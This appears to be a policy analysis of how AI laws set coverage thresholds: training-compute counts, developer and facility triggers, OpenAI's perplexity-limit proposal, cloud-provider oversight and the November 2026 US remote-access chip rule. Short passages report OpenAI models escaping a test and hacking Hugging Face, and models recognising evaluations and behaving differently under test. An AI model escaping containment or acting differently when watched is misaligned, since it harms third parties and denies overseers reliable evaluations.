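The EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP applies to cumulative training compute. Under a recital to the Act, this includes all work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If a developer uses 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to generate synthetic data and 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> passes the threshold even though no single stage does.

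California's definition adds up the compute used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate text with an old model, then trains a new one on that text, could argue that only the new model's training counts. A developer that distils a large model into a small one could make the same argument.

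The rules also differ when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that adds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning to a model that took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> stays below that one-third threshold of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, even though its own contribution equals the systemic-risk threshold. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the model, so fine-tuning another company's frontier model with modest compute does not qualify.

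### Why legislators chose training runs

Regulators would rather base duties on what a model can do, but Belfield points out that they often learn this only after training, or even after release. By then someone may have stolen the model or used it to cause harm. A developer can estimate training compute beforehand, because it has to reserve the chips and decide how long to run them. The EU Act relies on this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. SB 53 likewise covers a developer that has only started to train a frontier model.

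The trigger also works equally well for developers that rent compute and those that own it. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on Amazon's chips counts the same as one on Google's, and a regulator doesn't need to know who holds the lease. A high threshold keeps the burden on a few companies that can afford it. According to Belfield, only a handful of companies can do frontier training runs, and each does one or two a year.

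Those advantages depend on a close link between scale and capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that regulators could roughly predict a model's capability and focus on a few companies only while larger pretraining runs drove progress. Belfield concedes that the case for these rules would be much weaker if scaling failed or if algorithms or distributed training improved greatly.

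### What the count misses

Experiments are the largest omission. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a threshold on a single model's total would have covered little of the compute behind the company's progress. Counting experiments would also be awkward, because each one informs many later models and a regulator would have no obvious way to divide its operations among them.

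Reinforcement learning counts toward the thresholds, but its compute is hard to measure. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, a pretraining run would exceed California's threshold, while a reinforcement-learning run of the same length and cost would reach well under half of it. In early 2025, Caputo doubted that the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute could cover reasoning models without a strained reading. The recital's wording is broad enough to include the reinforcement learning that produces these models, but not the compute they use to reason once customers have them.

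No threshold in force counts the compute used for inference after release. Ansari describes this as the clearest loophole. A model that would need 10<sup>26</sup> training FLOP to answer well on a single attempt might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if it made many attempts and chose among them. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown a hundredfold saving across a wide range of tasks. But it is well established that more inference compute can make up for less training compute, since reasoning models improve when they use more compute on each answer.

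The strongest evidence against the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold is Anthropic's statement that most of its recent frontier models did not exceed it. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the total includes post-training. Those models are not frontier models under SB 53's definition. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because its statement covers only most of its recent models. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, thinks that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded the threshold.

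Nesov also guesses that training methods developed in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a developer with those methods could match it with 10<sup>26</sup>. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives annual efficiency gains of two- to sixfold, and at that rate a threefold saving takes seven to nineteen months. A fixed threshold can therefore stop covering a given level of capability within two years.

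A fixed threshold can also become too broad. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, warned that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in Anthropic's draft would eventually take in most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The cost of a training run at that threshold gives his warning some support. At 35% utilisation, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours, which would cost $10 to $13 million at typical contract prices from August 2025 and about $36 million at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Many start-ups can raise that much. A 10<sup>26</sup> run would cost at least $100 million, which far fewer can afford.

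Raising the threshold would exempt the start-ups but also more models that reach the frontier with relatively little compute. Legislators cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold, so most alternatives change what the law measures.

### Triggers on the developer

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating companies instead of models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and thresholds that legislators wrote before reasoning models appeared did not cover those models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. A company is a more stable unit to regulate, and rules for it could also cover its internal practices and unreleased models.

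A 2026 incident lends some support to that last point. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The harm happened during testing, so duties that begin at release would have come too late.

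The difficulty is deciding which companies to cover, and each candidate figure leaves someone out.

- Revenue is easy to check, but it measures sales. A lab with billions from investors and no product would fall below $500 million.
- R&D spending is closer to what drives capability, but it needs accounting rules for costs that developers spread over several years, as OpenAI did in 2024. A trigger at $1 billion, to take an illustrative figure, would have caught OpenAI and missed Z.ai, whose later model came within about seven months of the best closed models in cyber capabilities.
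- Accessible compute would cover experiments, training and inference together, whoever owns the chips. It would also catch a company that uses a million H100e to rank advertisements, unless the law left such work out.

Outside estimates are too imprecise to enforce a threshold on accessible compute. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic at the end of 2025 runs from 0.84 to 1.72 million H100e, so the company would be about as likely to fall above a 1.2 million threshold as below it. A regulator would need the developer's own records. Anthropic has offered something close to that, with a plan to embed independent evaluators who would have as much access as its internal risk assessors.

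Some critics of thresholds would go further and cap total compute. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on LessWrong, argues that limits on individual models let a lab keep improving its algorithms, so capabilities would jump when a pause on training ended. Caps on total compute would slow the algorithmic research too. In Tadepalli's model, where R&D compute has an exponent of 0.45, halving that compute would slow software progress by about 27%.

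### Triggers on the facility

Besides training runs, Executive Order 14110 covered data centres whose theoretical peak exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, as Caputo notes. Nobody has revived this second threshold, which equals about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. About 37,000 H100s can complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the order's threshold for training runs, in 90 days, so a developer could have crossed that threshold in a data centre too small for the order to cover.

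One advantage of a facility trigger is that data centres are hard to hide and their capacity changes slowly. Belfield proposes adding regular usage reports and audits to it. Under one such scheme, an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor would learn nothing else about its work.

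However, the reporting duty falls on whoever runs the data center. The Indiana campus that Amazon supplies to Anthropic had a peak of about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at the end of 2025, nine times the order's threshold, so the order would have required Amazon to report it. The report would have shown that someone could train a very large model there, but not whether anyone had. This approach also weakens as training takes less compute. backslashN points out that Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement, assumed that governments could monitor every cluster big enough to matter. If 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is enough to train a frontier model, governments would have many more clusters to monitor.

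### Counting development and deployment together

A law could count inference toward the total, so that a developer could not avoid the threshold by moving compute from training to use. But the compute used to serve a model mostly reflects its popularity. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100e to serve customers at the end of 2025. Even at 5% of peak speed, those chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four weeks. A harmless chatbot with enough users would also reach that total.

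Ansari therefore keeps training thresholds as a way to pick out models for attention and looks for separate controls on how companies run them. The paper describes twenty mechanisms, including monitoring requests and verifying which model a company is running. Fifteen of them already have a commercial technology behind them, but none would work against a state that ran the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting training operations does. Ansari reports that the most detailed defence of the EU threshold, by Erben and colleagues, is also limited to training and leaves inference as an open problem.

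### Triggers on measured capability

Under the EU Act, a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can still count as a systemic risk if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or reach. This closes the loophole on paper, but Caputo expects the Commission to rely mainly on the compute threshold in practice, because it has limited staff and the threshold helps it decide which models to examine.

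Evaluations have another weakness that the laws did not anticipate, which is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this to get worse as models improve. Results can be misleading if a model behaves differently under test. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a measure that is simpler than any evaluation of behaviour.

### The perplexity proposal

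Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Its logarithm is the loss that researchers already use to study scaling:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each correct token. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, the typical probability (a geometric mean) is about 50%.

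In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models on this measure and use it in shared safety standards. OpenAI released its own scores for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The essay proposes "common limits" that labs would promise not to cross until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

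Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores and found a decline of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the older rate and about seven weeks at the newer one, so a small disagreement over where to set a limit, or how to measure it, would now make much less difference to when the limit is reached.

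On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the limits loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

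#### What perplexity adds to a compute count

Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects how efficiently a developer uses compute. A developer that finds a method as effective as tripling its compute gets a better score from the same number of FLOP. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

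But it covers only pretraining. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little by OpenAI's own scores, because OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from reinforcement learning and reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored better than either. A limit set just above GPT-4 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's smaller reasoning models had overtaken GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks. A limit on training compute has the same flaw.

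Scores from different labs are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,300, its score is 0.54, and it appears far past the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for it was not hard. Choosing the test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI used a sample of its own code, which other labs can't access. A shared limit would need a text that every lab could use and none had trained on.

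Stein-Perlman adds that a lab could deliberately worsen its score while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees but thinks most alternatives are easier to game.

#### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. The reply listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, labs could game it easily, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last is the most serious for a regulator. A compute threshold that includes post-training at least counts the operations a lab moves there, whereas a limit on loss would not.

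The two companies agree on more than it might seem from their exchange. Both published figures that help competitors, and Pachocki had written of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Neither has supplied a measure of reinforcement learning that works across labs. Until someone does, perplexity would work better as an extra warning for models that reach the frontier with little compute than as a replacement for the legal thresholds.

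### A developer with a million rented chips

Tarn, an invented developer, owns no chips. It rents 1 million H100e from several cloud companies, earns $2 billion a year and sells its models in Europe and the United States. It uses most of its compute for experiments and for customers, and trains every model from scratch with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If all its chips were H100s working on one run at 35% utilisation, Tarn could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over three days.

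Which rules apply depends mostly on whether Tarn's models stay below California's line or Europe's as well.

| Rule | Models at 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Models at 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Applies | Does not apply, but the Commission can designate a model |
| EU basic duties for general-purpose models | Apply | Apply |
| California's SB 53 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
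| New York's RAISE Act | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The 10<sup>25</sup> line in Anthropic's draft bill | Would apply | Would not apply |
| A trigger at $1 billion of R&D compute a year | Would probably apply | Would probably apply |
| The revoked order's facility trigger | Would reach the owners of any large site | The same |
| A perplexity limit | Depends on the models' scores | Depends on the models' scores |

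The basic European duties, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data, apply to Tarn because the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. These duties do not include assessing catastrophic risks.

Tarn's revenue makes no difference in California, because the $500 million test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. Tarn could have more compute than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 and still not be required to have a safety framework there. The R&D trigger is the only one in the table that would probably apply to Tarn itself regardless of the size of its models. If Tarn spent half its compute on R&D and paid $1.60 per H100e-hour, its R&D bill would be about $7 billion a year, which its investors would have to cover.

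Tarn could still cross the threshold by accident. California counts the compute used for later improvements to a model toward the same total, so a model that began at 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> would become a frontier model after a further 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of reinforcement learning, even if Tarn spread the work over several small updates.

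## Regulating compute through the companies that rent it out

Tarn could train every model below the legal thresholds and have no obligations to California, but each cloud company that rents chips to it knows how many it supplies and for how long. A regulator could use those records to find large users of compute without waiting for developers to report a training run. Researchers proposed this in 2024 as a way to oversee frontier AI. In November 2026 the US government gave cloud companies a related duty, but its purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not legally buy.

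### Four jobs for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, and gives them four roles. Other industries already work this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding in cases the law specifies. Banks check who their customers are and act against money laundering.

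| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects models and data from theft and attack | Stopping an intruder from copying a model's parameters |
| Record keeping | Keeps high-level data on how customers use its chips | Recording a customer's total compute use |
| Verifying | Checks customers' identities and some of their claims | Testing whether a developer reported a run above a threshold |
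| Enforcing | Limits or withdraws compute when a customer breaks the rules | Disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm |

Reporting to the government is separate from keeping records, and a law would have to require it. A provider could keep records for years and hand them over only after an incident.

Regulators now rely largely on what developers report about themselves, so the proposal would give them a second source of information. It would burden few customers because it covers only workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. It also covers companies that supply compute to their own labs, since otherwise Google could avoid the duties by saying that DeepMind is not a customer. It excludes services that sell access to a finished model, so a business that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud would not be affected.

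### What a provider can observe

A provider has to know who is paying, which chips the customer reserved and for how long. It also collects basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think providers could use this information, most of which they already have, to estimate how much compute a workload consumed and whether it was large-scale training or inference.

If the provider had only billing data, its estimate of a training run's compute would be rough. Suppose a customer rents 37,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 80 million chip-hours. A pretraining run on those chips would total 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, California's threshold, at 35% utilisation, but only 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 15%. The provider would need measurements from the chips to know whether the run had reached the threshold.

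Training is easier to recognise when thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it is inference. The paper appeared in 2024, before developers relied on reinforcement learning as heavily as they do now, so training is probably harder to distinguish from inference today than the paper suggests.

A provider cannot find out what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps a workload secret even from the provider, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research. For now, a provider can tell a regulator that a company probably did a very large training run, but not whether the resulting model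 is dangerous.

### When a developer uses several providers

Each provider sees only the compute it supplies. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on one cloud, copies the parameters to a second cloud and continues training with another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The model's total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but neither provider recorded that much. The copying is easy, since a 10-gigabit connection can move a trillion-parameter model in under half an hour.

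A developer could also split a training run across several clouds, using methods that let copies of a model train separately and periodically exchange updates. Developers may use several clouds without intending to evade regulation. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, for ordinary commercial reasons.

Regulators could add up the compute that providers report, but they would need to recognise the same customer across reports, even when it rents through a subsidiary or a reseller. If OpenAI uses chips that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave, CoreWeave's records show only Microsoft as the customer.

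Even a correct total would not show how much compute went into any one training run. If three providers each reported 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training for one developer, the developer might have trained one model above the threshold or three below it, and the regulator would have to ask which. Pooled reports are therefore more useful as a reason to question a developer than as proof that it broke a rule. They work best for measuring the developer's accessible compute, which does not depend on how it divides its chips among models.

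### Rivals, privacy and cost

The most serious objection is that many providers compete with the developers they would oversee. The FTC found that providers already used information from their partners to plan data centres and develop their own models. A legal duty to examine customers' workloads would give Google an official reason to look more closely at Anthropic's, and a duty to enforce could give it a pretext for cutting Anthropic off. Conversely, Amazon earns so much from Anthropic, as supplier and shareholder, that it might hesitate to report a violation.

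Heim and colleagues recognise that oversight could affect competition but expect the effect to be limited, because only the largest providers and workloads would be involved. This is not very reassuring, since the largest providers are the ones with competing labs. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by letting providers collect only identity and usage data, requiring them to keep it from their own AI teams, and allowing them to cut off a customer only on a regulator's order. Providers would then have less discretion, but a slow regulator might take days to stop a dangerous system.

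Privacy is a smaller problem if providers record only chip-hours, which they need for billing anyway, but it grows as regulators ask for more information. Governments outside the United States may also object to American clouds reporting on their companies to the US government, and might stop buying from those clouds. Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation essential, because developers could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight.

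Most of the extra cost probably comes from checking who owns and controls each customer. Large clouds can spread that cost over many contracts. A hypothetical compliance programme costing $1 million a year would equal a tenth of the rent from a customer paying $10 million, but a negligible part of the $37 billion a year that Anthropic will owe SpaceX at full delivery. Strict checks could therefore drive small clouds out of the market and leave developers with even fewer suppliers.

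### Renting chips that a company could not buy

US export controls on AI chips originally covered the chips but not their use. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued an opinion that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS repeated that position in 2014, years before the first controls on AI chips. A Chinese company that could not have an advanced Nvidia chip shipped to Beijing could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

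A second gap concerned chip purchases. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. This requirement became unclear in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

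The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But BIS (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had. Renting remained legal, although in February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already called remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

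#### How much Chinese companies rented

Two known deals give some idea of the scale. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent secured 15,000 through contracts worth $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese provider. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100e, like those in the GB200, INF Tech rented about 5,800 H100e and Tencent about 38,000. Tencent's chips could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, if all were available for one run.

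A *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Parekh summarises found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that calling all of this evasion would be misleading, because much of it was a system the US government had chosen.

Rented chips are distinct from chips smuggled into China, although the debate often confuses them. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If the chips were H100s, that much IT power would support 1.0 million H100e, near the middle of Epoch AI's range of 300,000 to 1.6 million for smuggling in 2024 and 2025. If they were GB200s, it would support 1.8 million, which is above the range.

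Some of the evidence for smuggling is public. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping there. Taiwan reports where it ships a server, while China reports where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. Ordinary servers account for part of the gap, but servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. The trade figures leave out chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers remotely.

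#### What prompted the government to act

Washington came under more pressure in early November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials suspect the Singapore-based company of supplying Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month. In an interview, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, of The Information, describes a $7.5 billion chip gap that points to other intermediaries as well.

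The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were already finishing the remote access rule while the department faced criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on 16 November, the Monday after Huang's resignation. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

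### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau collects comments and decides whether to change it. It uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" throughout, following an executive order that replaced the term.

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip when the party doing so knows that a data centre will use it to provide a "significant volume" of compute to certain foreign-headquartered companies. It covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule does not declare the rental itself an export. It applies wherever the data centre is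 located, and BIS will review applications case by case.

Under US export rules, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a seller cannot avoid the duty by not asking. The rules also require data centres to check customers carefully, including for indirect Chinese ownership or control.

The rule also covers a cloud company that bought its chips for other customers. If it later begins to supply significant compute to a Chinese company, the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if that party took no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content does not apply.

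Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips could be a severe penalty for a cloud company that needs them every year.

#### The 12 million threshold

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the measure of chip performance in US export controls, and for an AI chip it can be calculated as

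TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. It performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, but each counts twice as much, so the result is the same. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
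| A100 | About 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Trainium2 | About 10,400 | 1,150 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 760 |
| GB200 | About 40,000 | 300 |

US export controls also use a threshold of 4,800 TPP, above which a single chip needs a licence for restricted destinations. A total of 12 million TPP equals 2,500 chips only if each chip barely reaches that threshold. An H100 has more than three times that TPP.

The limit is low compared with what a frontier developer uses. Renting 760 H100s costs $9 to $11 million a year at typical contract prices from August 2025. They would perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a fiftieth of California's. INF Tech's rental was nearly eight times the limit and Tencent's about fifty times.

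#### The site's capacity or the customer's use

The 12 million units count only the compute that a data centre provides to the restricted customers. Morrison Foerster explains that the control applies when these customers' access exceeds the threshold at one data centre or across "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a single unit. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating Chinese customers' compute from that of other customers.

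The operator of a campus with 100,000 H100s could therefore rent 500 to a Chinese company without needing a licence under this provision. The rule is less clear about renting 500 to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, because its opening pages refer to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. The two rentals would exceed the limit only if they were added together.

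The rule measures something close to accessible compute, since it counts the capacity a customer can use, whoever owns the chips. But it counts that capacity separately for each data centre or linked group. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,000 in total, and stay below the limit at each. The sites might count as linked if the developer connected them for one training run, but probably not if it used them for separate experiments or to serve customers.

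#### Recommendation systems and the five countries

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what people see. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same security threat. This lets a company such as ByteDance keep renting chips abroad for that purpose.

The exemption will probably be hard to police because the same chips can train a recommendation system or a language model. Heim and colleagues think a provider can recognise large-scale training, but telling one kind of training from another may require access to the customer's code. Without that access, the provider would depend on the customer's word or on indirect signs such as the size of the job.

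A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a local competitor would need one. Both would need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls under the rule.

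### Early effects

By early December the rule had been in force for about two weeks, so most of the evidence concerns suppliers' reactions. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in those countries that they cannot send even servers already ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused related loans.

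These reactions may be as much to the new licence requirement for the five countries as to the limit on remote access, and they show only that companies expect enforcement. Existing Chinese customers can keep their rented chips until at least February while providers apply for licences, and nobody outside the government knows how many BIS will grant.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. If the contracts averaged three years, that money would have rented about 300,000 H100e at $1.60 per H100e-hour, or about 106,000 at the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, so even the smaller number would be a considerable loss for them, although some of the business may have involved customers from other countries.

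SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to shift towards training at home and running inference overseas. The threshold gives them a reason to, because a company can divide inference among many small sites, each with fewer than 760 H100s, much more easily than it can divide a pretraining run. Chinese developers were already short of chips. Jing Yang reports that two leading developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have more money than compute to spend it on.

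Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule requires licences for exports, re-exports and transfers, so it may never require one for a chip that stays in the United States. Companies that lose rented capacity may also turn to smuggled chips, which no cloud provider would report.

Officials cannot enforce limits on remote access simply by inspecting shipments, the way they could with earlier controls. The Institute for Security and Technology describes these limits as a move towards managing how companies accumulate and use compute over time. BIS would need continuing evidence of who uses which chips, and the operators would hold most of it.

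Legal disputes are also likely. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier data-centre deployments "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could argue that BIS had told them renting was outside its authority. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

### Pending legislation and customer checks

The Remote Access Security Act would give the policy a firmer legal basis by treating certain kinds of remote access as exports that need a licence. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). In early December SemiAnalysis still listed it among forthcoming legislation. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

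The act could reach further than the November rule. Wiley Rein notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. If remote use counted as an export, the government could require a licence when someone in China used a data centre in the United States, even though no chip had crossed a border. The act's reach would depend on how BIS wrote the implementing regulations.

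Know-your-customer rules require compute providers to identify their customers. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the checks to American customers that used frontier-scale compute.

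SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which California enacted the next year, places no such duties on cloud companies.

Export controls have since brought back customer checks. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licences to export Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule adds checks on who owns and controls a data centre's customers.

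Both sets of checks cover who the customer is and where its parent company is based. A safety regulator would not learn from them that an American developer had begun a very large training run on rented chips, so Tarn's providers would have nothing to report.
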